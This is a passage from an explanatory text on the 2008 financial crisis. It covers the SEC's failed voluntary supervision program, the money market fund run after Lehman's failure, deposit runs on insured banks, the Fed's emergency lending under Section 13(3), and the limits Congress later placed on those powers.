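The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (September 25, 2008) examined the program. Scholl's *SEC Dropped The Ball*, for CBS News, reported that the auditors had found "serious deficiencies" in the SEC's oversight of Bear Stearns. They also found that the firm had sometimes failed to comply "with the spirit" of the program. Cox shut the program down on September 26 and said that "voluntary regulation does not work," according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*.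 The program no longer supervised any firms by then, because Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the last two independent firms in it, had become bank holding companies a few days earlier.

The program was weak partly because it was voluntary, and a supervisor has less leverage over firms that can leave. But that doesn't explain the flaw in the liquidity test. A compulsory program with the same test would also have passed Bear Stearns, and according to Cox, the models for commercial banks, whose supervision was compulsory, had the same gap.

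A stricter test, requiring firms to survive the loss of all their overnight repo, would have forced them to hold much more cash, borrow for longer periods or own fewer securities. Any of these would have cut into the profits that made overnight repo attractive. Commercial banks could borrow from the Fed if their lenders left. The SEC, which supervised Bear Stearns, had no power to lend, so it could only turn to the Fed for help when the firm ran out of cash.

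## Money market funds and the run of September 2008

Money market funds were among those that stopped lending to Lehman Brothers in its last week. Some also held Lehman's unsecured short-term debt when the firm filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. The next day one of them, the Reserve Primary Fund, announced that its $1 shares were worth 97 cents. Investors tried to pull about $300 billion out of similar funds that week, which left the funds with less to lend to banks and companies.

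### How a fund could promise $1 a share

A money market fund has no owners' capital or insurance behind it, so it passes its gains and losses on to its shareholders. Its share price should therefore move a little every day, as it does at other mutual funds. According to the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, the first money market fund avoided this by rounding its share price to the nearest cent. Another early fund used amortized cost, a method that ignores market prices.

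Suppose a fund pays $99 for a note that will repay $100 in 100 days. Under amortized cost accounting, the fund adds one cent to the note's recorded value each day. After 50 days the recorded value is $99.50, even if interest rates have risen and a buyer would pay only $99.30. If the fund holds the note until it matures and the borrower pays, the fund receives $100 and the difference disappears.

The SEC first allowed these methods fund by fund, then permitted them generally in July 1983 through Rule 2a-7. The SEC (1983) reasoned that debt held to maturity eventually pays its full amount, whatever its market price before then. To keep a fixed price, a fund could buy only high-quality debt due within about a year, and its holdings had to mature in 120 days or less on average. The SEC had cut that limit to 90 days by 2008. According to Kacperczyk and Schnabl's *How Safe Are Money Market Funds?*,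 a fund could also put no more than 5 percent of its assets in the debt of any one issuer with the highest rating.

A fund using amortized cost also had to track the market value of its holdings per share, now called the shadow price. If this differed from $1 by more than half a cent, the directors had to decide what to do. A fund worth 99.5 cents a share could therefore keep redeeming shares at $1, but one worth 99.4 cents risked "breaking the buck," or repricing its shares below $1.

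At first the SEC wanted each fund to choose between amortized cost and rounding, but it let funds combine them after the industry objected. It pointed out that a fund might need to round after taking an actual loss, for example on a security it had sold. A fund can't use future interest to make up such a loss because tax rules effectively make it pay out its earnings, according to the SEC staff report *Response to Questions Posed by Commissioners Aguilar, Paredes, and Gallagher* (2012).

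Critics have called amortized cost an "accounting gimmick," a charge the Investment Company Institute rejects. The method is reasonable for a fund that can hold its investments until they mature. But shareholders can ask for their money on any business day, and if enough of them do, the fund has to sell investments early at market prices, which amortized cost does not reflect.

### The advantage of leaving first

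A fund with 100 shares might hold investments worth $99.60. Each share is worth 99.6 cents, but the fund rounds this up and pays $1 to anyone who redeems. If the owners of 50 shares redeem, the fund pays them $50 and has $49.60 left for the other 50 shares, or 99.2 cents each. The remaining owners now bear the whole 40-cent loss, and the fund can no longer round their shares up to $1, even though its investments have not lost any more value.

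If the original loss is *L* dollars per share and a fraction *f* of the shares leaves at $1, each remaining share is worth 1 − *L*/(1 − *f*). In this example, *L* is 0.004:

| Shares redeemed at $1 | Assets left | Value of each remaining share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $99.60 | 99.6 cents |
| 20 | $79.60 | 99.5 cents |
| 50 | $49.60 | 99.2 cents |
| 80 | $19.60 | 98.0 cents |
| 95 | $4.60 | 92.0 cents |

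The fund reaches its limit when investors have redeemed a fifth of the shares. The table also leaves out the cost of raising cash. If the fund had to sell at half a percent below market value, paying out $50 would use up about $50.25 of assets, and the remaining shares would be worth 98.7 cents each. Other funds that owned the same securities would then have to use the lower prices to calculate their own shadow prices.

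A money market fund that has already taken a loss is in some ways in a worse position than the bank in the Diamond–Dybvig model, where depositors do better by waiting unless more than 56 percent of them are likely to withdraw. A shareholder in the fund gets $1 by leaving now and at best $1 plus a day's interest by leaving tomorrow. At 3 percent a year, that interest is less than a hundredth of a cent per share, so even a small chance that others will leave is a reason to leave now.

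Before 2008, shareholders rarely had to think about this, because the companies that managed the funds, known as sponsors, usually covered losses. SEC staff cite an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that at least 145 American funds received such help before 2007. Sponsors had no contractual duty to provide it and did not disclose it right away. SEC amendments from 1991 required funds to warn investors that their shares had no government insurance and might not stay at $1, but before 2008 only one fund had broken the buck, in 1994.

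### Why the Reserve Primary Fund owned Lehman debt

For most of their history, money market funds had little opportunity to take risks. Kacperczyk and Schnabl estimate that before August 2007, the riskiest debt the funds could buy paid at most 0.25 percentage points more than Treasury bills. After the run on asset-backed commercial paper, investors wanted more interest to lend to financial firms, and by March 2008 the gap had reached 1.25 points. A fund could now earn much more than its competitors by buying the riskiest debt and still follow Rule 2a-7, because the rule relied on ratings and maturities, not interest rates.

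Investors put more money into funds that did this. Prime funds can buy private debt as well as government securities. Among prime funds for institutions, a yield higher by a typical amount (one standard deviation) was associated with 43 percent faster growth in assets over a year. These institutions were mostly companies and other large organizations, which watched yields more closely than households did.

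Kacperczyk and Schnabl compare two funds that had looked much alike:

| | Reserve Primary Fund | Fidelity Institutional Prime |
|---|---|---|
| Assets before August 2007 | About $25 billion | About $25 billion |
| Yield after August 2007, relative to similar funds | Rose by about 0.5 points | Stayed about the same |
| Growth in assets by August 2008, beyond the average for similar funds | 140 percent | 40 percent |
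| Sponsor's other business | Almost none | 252 other mutual funds with $814 billion |

Bruce Bent, who had founded the first money market fund, owned the company that ran the Reserve Primary Fund. The fund held no Lehman paper before August 2007. It had bought $375 million by November and held $775 million by May 2008, two months after Bear Stearns collapsed.

Fidelity had a reason to be more careful, since a failed money fund could have driven customers out of its other funds. Across the industry, funds whose sponsors had less other business took more risk. The average effect was modest, with a fund yielding only about 0.03 percentage points more when institutional prime funds' share of its sponsor's business was one standard deviation larger. But the result holds when Kacperczyk and Schnabl leave out the Reserve fund, and it doesn't appear among funds for households, who were less sensitive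 to yield.

Investors moved money into riskier money market funds for a year, then pulled it out within days. Each could collect the extra interest and still expect to get out at $1 a share. This does not fit the argument, made by some economists, that the threat of a run makes bankers careful because depositors will leave a reckless bank.

### Breaking the buck

When Lehman failed, the Reserve Primary Fund had about $62.5 billion in assets, including $785 million of Lehman debt. Investors began asking for their money back that day. On September 16, the fund declared the Lehman debt worthless and priced its shares at 97 cents, according to InvestmentNews' *The Reserve ordered to pay remaining $3.5B to investors*.

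The Lehman loss, about 1.3 percent of the fund, would by itself have lowered the value of each share only to about 98.7 cents. But Kacperczyk and Schnabl report that the fund had paid out $10.8 billion and faced requests for another $28 billion. If all of that money had left at $1 a share, the whole loss would have fallen on the remaining $23.7 billion, making each remaining share worth about 96.7 cents. That closely matches the official closing price of 96.67 cents, which suggests that redemptions accounted for more than half of the drop below $1, by the same arithmetic as in the 100-share example.

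The sponsor did not have the money to cover the gap, and the fund stopped paying. Within four days, investors had asked to withdraw about $60 billion of the fund's $62.5 billion.

Investors in the Reserve Primary Fund eventually got nearly all of their money back. The SEC's *Reserve Primary Fund Distributes Assets to Investors* (2010) put the total at more than 98 cents on the dollar after a $3.4 billion payment in January 2010. Crane Data reported that the fund later sold its Lehman debt for 22 cents on the dollar. The fund's managers put the final recovery at about 99 percent.

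The loss was small for an investment, but shareholders had treated the money as cash, and some waited more than 16 months for it, partly because the fund had held back $3.5 billion to cover the cost of lawsuits. About 30 suits were already under way when the SEC proposed dividing what was left in proportion to each investor's shares. It said investors would otherwise have raced each other for court judgments against a limited pool of money, much as in the original run.

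### Withdrawals from other funds

Investors began leaving prime funds on Friday, September 12, before Lehman's bankruptcy. Institutional funds had their worst day on Wednesday, September 17, when they lost more than 10 percent of their assets. Household withdrawals were much smaller and peaked a day later, after the news had spread. Outflows slowed after September 19, when the Treasury announced it would guarantee fund shares.

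*Runs on Money Market Funds* (Schmidt, Timmermann and Wermers, 2014) puts institutional withdrawals from prime funds at about $300 billion for the week of September 15–19. That figure includes requests that the Reserve fund did not pay, so somewhat less money left the funds. Many of the other funds held little or no Lehman debt, and none announced that week that it had broken the buck.

SEC staff found that from September 2 to October 7, prime funds shrank by $498 billion, or 24 percent, while funds holding mainly government debt grew by $409 billion, or 44 percent. Much of the money therefore seems to have moved from prime funds to government funds. Government funds also offered a $1 share price and the right to withdraw at any time, so investors were evidently seeking safer assets rather than avoiding those features.

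Several more funds would have broken the buck without help. Any fund that joined the Treasury's guarantee program had to report if its shadow price fell below 99.75 cents. Of the 74 share classes that reported, 29 had been below 99.5 cents at least once between September 5 and October 17.

It is hard to say exactly how many funds their sponsors rescued. Kacperczyk and Schnabl count 28 cases in the week after Lehman failed, using letters in which the SEC allowed sponsors to help. The Investment Company Institute objects to counts based on such permissions because in at least 60 cases during 2007 and 2008 the sponsor never paid anything. A more reliable study, published by the Boston Fed, counted actual payments. It found that 78 of 341 funds disclosed support between 2007 and 2011, and that 31 of them received more than half a percent of their assets, roughly the loss a fund could hide by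 rounding.

### Who ran, and why

Schmidt and colleagues used daily records to distinguish withdrawals prompted by bad investments from those prompted by fear that other investors would leave. Many funds sell several classes of shares in the same portfolio. Large investors buy a class with low fees and a high minimum investment, while smaller investors pay higher fees. All classes share losses and any rescue by the sponsor equally, so if investors withdraw more heavily from one class than another, the difference must come from the investors rather than the portfolio.

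The largest investors withdrew most heavily. Share classes with fees below 0.15 percent a year typically required at least $10 million, while those with fees above 0.45 percent typically required at least $25,000. During the week of September 15–19, the low-fee classes lost about 35 percent more of their assets than the high-fee classes. These were all institutional classes, so the gap was between very large institutions and smaller ones.

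Large investors might simply have known more about the portfolio. To test this, Schmidt and colleagues looked at how large investors reacted when smaller investors in the same fund left. The smaller investors seemed to know little about the fund's assets, so their withdrawals were weak evidence of whether those assets were good. But if smaller investors owned most of the fund, their withdrawals would use up its cash.

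Between September 10 and 16, large investors' reaction to smaller investors' withdrawals depended on how much of the fund the smaller investors owned. When smaller investors owned nearly the whole fund and withdrew 1 percent of their money, large investors withdrew about 0.8 percent of theirs the next day, but they hardly reacted when smaller investors owned very little of it. This is good evidence of a run in the strict sense, since the large investors seem to have responded to the danger posed by other people's withdrawals. From September 17 to 19, the pattern appeared only in withdrawals made on the same day, which is weaker evidence because both groups might have been reacting to the same news.

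Investors also withdrew more from funds with high yields, few easily sold assets and a sponsor that depended heavily on institutional prime funds. In a simulation, a fund with an unusually high yield had a 7.8 percent chance of losing more than 40 percent of its assets to withdrawals that week, compared with 1.1 percent for a fund with an unusually low yield. But even funds with fairly safe characteristics had a significant chance of losing a quarter of their assets in one day, which investment quality alone does not explain well. The published version, *Runs on Money Market Mutual Funds* (Schmidt, Timmermann and Wermers, 2016), also finds the pattern consistent with a model in which investors act partly on what they expect others to do.

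Two other studies also found larger outflows at riskier funds. McCabe (2010), in *The Cross Section of Money Market Fund Risks and Financial Crises*, examined the risks from a fund's assets, investors and sponsor, and found larger outflows at funds with higher past yields, a history of volatile flows, or sponsors that markets considered more likely to default. Kacperczyk and Schnabl found larger withdrawals from funds with higher yields and from funds whose sponsors had less business outside money market funds. But their measure covers September 18 to 25, so it misses the worst day of the run and includes several days after the Treasury's announcement.

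### Was it contagion?

The Cato Institute argues that these facts contradict the usual account, in which panic spread from the Reserve fund to the rest of the industry. It treats contagion as an indiscriminate run and points out that investors were selective. Institutional funds accounted for 95 percent of net withdrawals from prime funds, funds with troubled sponsors lost more, and many prime funds gained money. In a longer paper, the Cato Institute says investors often made these choices because of legal or regulatory requirements.

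Cato is right that the withdrawals were far from random. On September 17, the hardest-hit tenth of institutional prime funds lost more than 15 percent of their assets, while the median fund lost about 2 percent. Earlier trouble at individual funds had not usually spread. The SEC staff list 11 episodes outside the 2008 crisis that affected 158 funds without causing a wider run, though investors may not have known about them at the time.

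Inflows to some prime funds are weaker evidence than they appear, because institutional cash moves around a lot. Cato quotes the SEC staff's finding that many prime funds took in more than 5 or 10 percent of their assets in a week during the crisis, but the same staff report shows weekly inflows of that size at about one fund in 20 in ordinary times. A typical fund still had net outflows at the peak.

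The definition is a larger problem, because a run can spread without being indiscriminate. It can start with real doubts about a fund and grow because each investor wants to leave before the others. The share-class evidence suggests this happened inside many funds. It is less clear how much of the withdrawals the Reserve fund's announcement caused, because Lehman's failure, the rescue of the insurer AIG and the 97-cent price came within two days. The SEC staff concluded that no single explanation could account for the withdrawals.

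By the end of 2007, according to Cato, regulated banks sponsored funds that held 52 percent of institutional prime assets. Kacperczyk and Schnabl find that funds belonging to financial conglomerates, including banks, were about 29 percentage points more likely to get support after Lehman failed. But even bank-sponsored funds lacked the contracts that supported much asset-backed commercial paper, so their investors could only hope for a rescue.

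### Borrowers who lost their lender

Withdrawals can force a fund to lend less even if it sells nothing at a loss. Suppose $2 billion of a fund's loans come due this week, and it would normally lend that money out again. If shareholders withdraw $1.5 billion, the fund can pay them from the maturing loans, but then it has only $500 million to lend. The borrowers have to find the other $1.5 billion elsewhere, even if the fund has no doubts about their ability to repay.

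Money market funds cut their commercial paper holdings by about $170 billion, or 25 percent, in September 2008, according to government figures that Cato quotes. A fund expecting more withdrawals also had reason to lend for shorter periods.

*When Safe Proved Risky*, by Kacperczyk and Schnabl, reports that financial firms had issued 92 percent of all commercial paper at the beginning of 2007. European banks were also exposed because, as Turner explains, they had borrowed short-term dollars from American money funds and invested heavily in American securitized loans. Nonfinancial companies relied on commercial paper much less. SEC staff estimated that it made up about 1 percent of their market borrowing and bank loans in 2012, though some individual companies may have used it heavily.

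Cato objects to official claims that short-term credit markets "froze." Total commercial paper fell by $207 billion, or 11 percent, in the second half of September, and $1.6 trillion was still outstanding on October 1. Since most paper matures within days, Cato estimates that at least $800 billion of this was newly issued. "Frozen" is therefore too strong a word for the whole market, but the figures don't show how far it would have shrunk without government support, because by October 1 the Treasury had offered its guarantee and the Fed was financing purchases of asset-backed paper from the funds.

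## How protections for banks were extended to non-banks during the crisis

None of the borrowers that lost their funding in 2007 and 2008 had federal insurance of their own, and the investment banks and money market funds had no regular access to Fed loans. Between March and November 2008, the Fed, the Treasury and the FDIC gave them temporary versions of both protections. Insured banks also had runs that year, which are the closest thing to a test of how well the original protections worked.

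### Insured and uninsured deposits in 2008

Stokey and Lucas wrote that commercial banks had no runs in the crisis, but bank records show otherwise. Rose (2014), in *Old-Fashioned Deposit Runs*, used regulators' reviews, court documents and company filings to trace large withdrawals, including these:

| Institution | Start of withdrawals | Duration | Amount | Share of deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
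| Wachovia | April 15 | 2 weeks | $15 billion | 3.6% |
| IndyMac | June 27 | 2 weeks | $1.55 billion | 8.4% |
| Washington Mutual | July 11 | 23 days | $9.1 billion | 4.9% |
| Washington Mutual | September 8 | 16 days | $18.7 billion | 10.1% |
| Wachovia | September 26 | 8 days | $10 billion | 2.4% |

IndyMac, a California mortgage lender, failed on July 11. The Los Angeles Times' *FDIC limits make sense -- in principle* (2008) described how customers with more than the insured amount found that the limit was enforced. The first run on Washington Mutual began the same day. In one of its runs, the bank lost 13 percent of its uninsured deposits but only 2 percent of its insured ones. Companies also withdrew deposits above the limit from Wachovia.

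The gap suggests that insurance worked, since both groups of depositors had money in the same bank and could read the same news. But some of the gap at Washington Mutual would probably have existed without insurance, because large depositors may run more readily anyway. Rose cites a sample of banks that suspended operations between 1929 and 1933, before federal insurance existed. Accounts under $1,000 shrank by 15 percent, and those of $25,000 or more by 64 percent. Large depositors could move money by check or bank transfer, and some had inside information.

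*Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks* (Martin, Puri and Ufier, 2018) uses daily records of every account at a bank with about $2 billion in assets that later failed. In 2006, owners of uninsured checking and savings accounts were 2.5 percentage points more likely than owners of insured ones to withdraw most of their money. After a regulator publicly ordered the bank to fix its problems, the difference was 18 percentage points.

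Better evidence comes from October 3, 2008, when Congress raised the insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000. Martin and colleagues compared withdrawals of newly insured deposits in the 36 days before and after the change. The chance that an owner would withdraw most of a deposit fell from 5.1 to 4.7 percent, and for fixed-term deposits from 8.1 to 5.1 percent. The government was taking other emergency steps in the same weeks, so the higher limit may not explain the whole decline.

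The same bank also illustrates the moral hazard of deposit insurance, which Kareken and Wallace had described in 1978. In its last year, it replaced about a third of its deposits, mostly with term deposits that paid above-market interest and were just small enough to be insured. About half of the new money arrived in the last 90 days, after public reports showed that the bank had almost no capital left. Almost 500 banks failed between 2008 and 2013, costing the insurance fund about $73 billion.

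Officials in the 1930s had left large deposits uninsured because they thought large depositors were well informed and would discipline badly run banks. The academic Preston warned in 1933 that runs might remain a hazard even if insurance fully covered 99 percent of depositors, because corporate treasurers had caused much of the trouble that March.

### A lending power from 1932

The Fed's ordinary lending rules restricted who could borrow, for how long and against what collateral. To lend to investment banks, it used Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in July 1932. This section let the Fed lend to any "individual, partnership, or corporation" in "unusual and exigent circumstances." At least five members of the Fed's Board had to agree, the borrower had to provide security that satisfied the regional Reserve Bank, and there had to be evidence that the borrower could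 not get enough credit from other banks.

Sastry (2018), in *The Political Origins of Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act*, concludes from the legislative history that Congress meant Section 13(3) to help individuals and ordinary businesses that could not get private loans, rather than investment banks. According to Wheelock, in *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, the Fed made only 123 such loans between 1932 and 1936, totaling $1.5 million. It then made no loans to non-banks under this power until 2008.

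In 1991, Congress made the section much more useful by no longer requiring borrowers to have the kinds of collateral that banks could use at the Fed. Senator Christopher Dodd explained that the Fed should be able to lend to securities firms in an event like the 1987 stock market crash, so at least one legislator had foreseen part of what happened in 2008. But the power remained obscure. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* quotes a 2002 review reporting that some people considered it "a harmless anachronism" and others "a ticking time bomb of political chicanery."

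### What the government offered

The table lists the main measures in order of announcement. The peaks for the Fed's programs come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Date in 2008 | Measure | Recipients | How it worked | Peak size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 11 | Term Securities Lending Facility | Large securities dealers | The Fed lent Treasury securities for 28 days against other bonds | $236 billion |
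| March 16 | Primary Dealer Credit Facility | The same dealers | The Fed lent cash overnight against collateral | $147 billion |
| September 19 | Money fund liquidity facility (AMLF) | Money market funds, through banks | The Fed financed banks' purchases of asset-backed paper from the funds | $152 billion |
| September 19 | Treasury guarantee | Money market fund shareholders | The Treasury promised $1 a share on existing balances | More than $3 trillion covered |
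| October 3 | Higher deposit insurance limit | Bank depositors | Congress raised the limit to $250,000 | Not a lending program |
| October 7 | Commercial Paper Funding Facility | Companies and conduits that issued paper | A company created by the Fed bought new three-month paper | $348 billion |
| October 14 | FDIC guarantees | Banks and their parent companies | The FDIC guaranteed new bank debt and business checking accounts | About $346 billion of debt |
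| November 25 | Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility | Buyers of securitized loans | The Fed lent to investors for three to five years | $48 billion |

The first program helped dealers whose repo lenders would no longer accept mortgage bonds. A dealer could exchange the bonds for Treasury securities, then borrow cash against those. But the program came too late for Bear Stearns, which ran out of cash two days after the announcement. On March 14 the New York Fed lent it $12.9 billion through JPMorgan Chase. To support the sale to JPMorgan, the Fed then lent $29 billion to a new company, Maiden Lane, which bought about $30 billion of Bear Stearns's mortgage assets.

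The facility announced that weekend let dealers borrow from the Fed much as commercial banks already could. If a repo lender refused to renew a loan, the dealer could bring the collateral to the Fed and borrow overnight at the same rate as a bank. *Federal Reserve System* (2011), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, puts peak lending at $130 billion and separately lists up to $41 billion in similar loans to dealers' affiliates.

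Lehman Brothers could use this facility too, but it still failed. The next day, September 16, the Fed offered a credit line of up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. The Fed was trying to keep one company from collapsing, as it had with Bear Stearns, while the broader programs were open to any eligible borrower in a market.

Three days later, the Fed and the Treasury announced separate measures for money market funds. The Fed's measure was indirect, partly because it could lend money but could not simply buy the funds' investments. The funds also did not want to borrow, since debt would increase any loss for the shareholders who stayed.

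Suppose a fund carried asset-backed paper on its books at $99.50, but the best market offer was $98. Under the Fed's program, a bank could buy the paper for $99.50 with money borrowed from the Boston Fed, using the paper as collateral. If the issuer paid, the bank repaid the loan and kept the difference between the interest on the paper and on the loan. If the issuer defaulted, the Fed could take the paper but not pursue the bank for the rest of the loan. The sale let the fund pay departing shareholders without leaving a $1.50 loss for the others.

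The Treasury's guarantee addressed the same fear more directly, since a shareholder who expects to get $1 regardless has little reason to withdraw first. The Treasury backed it with the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress had created in 1934 to manage the dollar's exchange rate. Funds paid a fee to take part. The guarantee covered only money already in the funds on September 19, so bank depositors could not gain protection by moving their money into them.

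The funds still had less to lend, and many companies could sell commercial paper only for very short periods. The October 7 program let companies borrow for three months. The program also stretched the Fed's legal power, because Section 13(3) allowed loans and these were purchases. The Fed therefore created a company and lent it money to buy the paper. Some of the paper had no collateral, so the Fed charged issuers additional fees.

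The FDIC's program of October 14 was mainly for banks, but their parent companies could also use it. It guaranteed new debt that investors were reluctant to buy, and it removed the insurance limit on the accounts that businesses use to pay wages and bills. The FDIC said it was responding to companies moving their accounts out of banks. Martin and colleagues found that accounts eligible for this guarantee became nearly 10 percentage points less likely to lose most of their money, although they had not been unusually stable in 2006.

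### Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley become bank holding companies

On Sunday, September 21, the Fed approved applications by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies, companies that own banks and that the Fed supervises. Bear Stearns and Lehman were already gone, and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, so the approvals left no large independent investment bank.

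The two firms could already borrow through the dealer facility, so the change expanded their access to cash less than one might expect. That day the Fed also authorized loans to the London securities businesses of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch, according to Sastry. The GAO later found that the Fed had not fully documented its reasons for lending to such affiliates.

The more lasting effects were permanent Fed supervision and a stronger basis for raising deposits through the firms' banks. As bank holding companies, they could also sell debt guaranteed by the FDIC, and both did. Legal form determined which firms banking law covered, so a firm that had been outside it for decades could come under it over a weekend by changing its form, without changing its assets or debts.

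### Did the measures work?

Withdrawals from money market funds slowed after September 19. The timing alone does not show which measure helped, because the Fed and the Treasury made their announcements on the same morning, and the Treasury also presented its plan to buy $700 billion of troubled assets.

In *How Effective Were the Federal Reserve Emergency Liquidity Facilities?*, Duygan-Bump, Parkinson and colleagues (2010) tried to separate the effects of the Fed's money fund facility from those of the Treasury's guarantee. They all worked at the Fed and had records of every loan under the facility. The facility covered only asset-backed commercial paper, while the guarantee covered everything in a fund. If the facility made a difference, funds with more asset-backed commercial paper should therefore have improved more after the announcement.

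In a test covering September 12 to 26, funds with more asset-backed paper lost more money to withdrawals before September 19, but their flows then improved by more than those of other funds. The funds with the largest withdrawals were also the most likely to use the program in its first two months, which fits its purpose. In all, 105 funds sold paper through it, about 42 percent of those eligible.

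The comparison assumes that the Treasury's guarantee helped all funds about equally. That is doubtful, because investors value a guarantee more when they distrust their fund, and they had been leaving the funds with the most asset-backed paper. Some of those funds' recovery may therefore have been due to the guarantee.

A second, more convincing test compared the interest rate on a conduit's asset-backed paper with the rate on unsecured paper from the bank that sponsored it. Both depended on the health of the same bank, but only the asset-backed paper was eligible for the Fed's program. After the announcement, the rate on asset-backed paper fell by about 0.8 percentage points relative to the sponsor's unsecured paper. That is a large change, given that rates in this period averaged 4.8 percent for asset-backed paper and 2.2 percent for unsecured financial paper. The data cover only nine days,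 so they are much better evidence of immediate relief than of a lasting effect.

By the spring of 2009, shareholders were no longer leaving in large numbers, and funds were more likely to sell paper through the program if the paper's sponsor looked risky. This suggests that some funds were passing credit risk to the Fed. In June the Fed limited the program to funds that had lost at least 5 percent of their assets to withdrawals in a day, or 10 percent in five business days.

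There is less direct evidence for the other programs. Gorton and colleagues' study of collateral shows that firms took bonds with rising repo haircuts to the Fed, which suggests they needed the loans, but it does not show what would have happened without them. In October, the Treasury also began buying shares in banks to rebuild their capital. Fed loans can help a firm that is short of cash, but they do not make up for losses. Stokey and Lucas credit "massive lending by the Fed" with ending the financial crisis by the end of 2008, but the lending and the new capital came too close together to tell how much each contributed.

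Loans under Section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion in November 2008. Borrowers repaid all of them with interest, and the Congressional Research Service puts the Fed's profit at more than $30 billion, over half of it from AIG. This is good evidence that the Fed was mostly lending against assets whose prices would recover, but weaker evidence that the loans were safe when the Fed made them, because asset prices might have fallen much further if the rescue had failed. GAO found that the Fed had not tracked how much it could lose across all the programs in a bad economy.

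### Could the Fed have saved Lehman?

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed, later testified that it had not rescued Lehman because the firm lacked adequate collateral. On this view, Lehman was insolvent, so a loan would have amounted to a gift, which the law did not allow. Lehman also had no buyer ready to guarantee its debts, as JPMorgan had done for Bear Stearns. A loan might have paid for a few more days of withdrawals and left the Fed with the losses.

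The economist Laurence Ball argues in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) that Lehman had enough collateral for the loan it needed, and that officials did not base their decision on a serious examination of that collateral. In Ball's account, they chose not to lend because of political pressure and because they underestimated the damage a bankruptcy would do. The Fed's treatment of AIG gives this argument some support. The day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the Fed approved the credit line for AIG, secured by the company's general assets instead of specific securities.

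The wording of the law makes it hard to separate what the Fed was allowed to do from what it chose to do. A loan had to be secured "to the satisfaction of" the Reserve Bank, so whether collateral was good enough depended largely on the judgment of the officials deciding whether to lend. Unlike Lehman, AIG owned profitable insurance businesses, but the Fed had to value both companies quickly while markets were falling.

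The evidence probably favors Ball on the narrow legal question, since nothing in the text clearly ruled out a short-term secured loan to Lehman. It is much less clear that such a loan would have saved the firm. That would have depended on whether Lehman was solvent and whether its lenders and clients came back.

The Fed's discretion may also have made Lehman's failure worse. Some observers think investors had expected Lehman to get the same help as Bear Stearns and panicked when it did not. Unlike bank depositors, who could look up the insurance limit, an investment bank's lenders had to guess what officials would decide.

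### How Congress narrowed these powers

The loans to single companies were especially unpopular. William Poole, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, believed that the Fed had abused its emergency powers. In testimony to Congress, summarized in Poole (2012), he argued that elected legislators should, as a matter of principle, decide how to use the government's credit.

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, the main reform law after the crisis, kept Section 13(3) but removed the words "individual, partnership, or corporation." The Fed may now lend under it only through programs with "broad-based eligibility," and only to supply cash to the financial system, not to help a failing company. The Fed also needs the Treasury secretary's approval. A 2015 Fed rule requires at least five eligible borrowers and an interest rate above the normal market rate. Under these rules, the Fed could still set up a facility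 for dealers or commercial paper, but it could not repeat its loans to Bear Stearns and AIG. Congress created a separate process for large failing firms, modeled on the way the FDIC closes banks.

Congress also limited future guarantees. In October 2008, two weeks after the Treasury used the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money funds, Congress barred it from doing so again. Under Dodd–Frank, the FDIC needs approval from Congress before it can guarantee bank debt on a large scale again.

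Supporters of these limits argue that firms will take more risk if they expect a rescue. Before 2008, firms had little reason to expect one, because the Fed had not used its emergency lending power for non-banks in over 70 years, but now they do. Bernanke compared abolishing emergency lending to closing the fire department to encourage fire safety, and argued that a stricter fire code is the better answer. Jerome Powell, then a Fed governor, opposed further limits on the grounds that nobody can predict where the next threat will emerge.

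Publishing borrowers' names may matter as much as the formal limits. The Fed must now disclose the names about a year after a program closes. Firms may hesitate to borrow for fear of looking weak, as banks did in 1932 when the RFC's list of borrowers became public. The delay should reduce this problem but probably won't remove it.

### Old powers and new money

The government could act within days because it already had broad powers under Section 13(3) and the Exchange Stabilization Fund. Congress, by contrast, took two weeks to pass the $700 billion bank rescue after the Treasury proposed it, and the House rejected it once. The laws behind the existing powers dated from the 1930s and were not written for money market funds. Their broad wording let officials protect markets that hardly existed when Congress passed them, but it also let officials choose whom to save.

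The other requirement was a lender that could not run out of money. A bank that promises to support a conduit has to find the cash, perhaps while its own lenders are withdrawing theirs. But the Fed creates the money it lends by adding to the accounts that banks hold with it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Turmoil*, the Fed's balance sheet had grown by $1.4 trillion at its peak in December 2008.

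## What the reforms after 2008 covered, and the runs of 2020 and 2023

The guarantees of 2008 were temporary, so Congress and the regulators had to decide what should replace them. They fixed several of the weaknesses that had caused the runs. In 2010, for example, bank regulators ended the exemption that had let banks leave conduit assets out of their capital calculations. But in March 2020 investors ran from money market funds that the SEC had already reformed twice, and in March 2023 depositors ran from Silicon Valley Bank, an insured and supervised commercial bank. Both runs hit institutions that the rules covered, so the common complaint that regulators prepare for the previous crisis only partly explains them.

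### Designating companies one at a time

The Dodd–Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which the Treasury secretary chairs and whose voting members are mostly the heads of the federal financial regulators. FSOC can place a non-bank financial company under Fed supervision, a step known as designation. According to FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), at least two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury secretary, must agree that the company's distress, or its size, activities or connections, could threaten the country's financial stability. The Fed then sets safety standards for the company.

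On paper, this corrected the flaw in the laws of the 1930s, which had tied bank supervision to a bank charter. Officials could now extend the perimeter to a financial company without waiting for Congress or for the company to change its legal form. They used the power on four companies, and all four were free of it by the end of 2018:

| Company | Designated | Released | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|
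| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | It sold most of its lending business and cut its short-term borrowing |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The council voted 6–3 to release it, after it had become much smaller |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council reassessed the risk and released it, although it had not shrunk |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal court overturned the designation |

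GE Capital is the best evidence that designation could work. It was a large lender that relied on commercial paper and needed the Fed's commercial paper program in 2008. After designation, it shrank and had less debt vulnerable to a run. Its parent, General Electric, also had commercial reasons to leave finance, so designation may only have hastened the decision.

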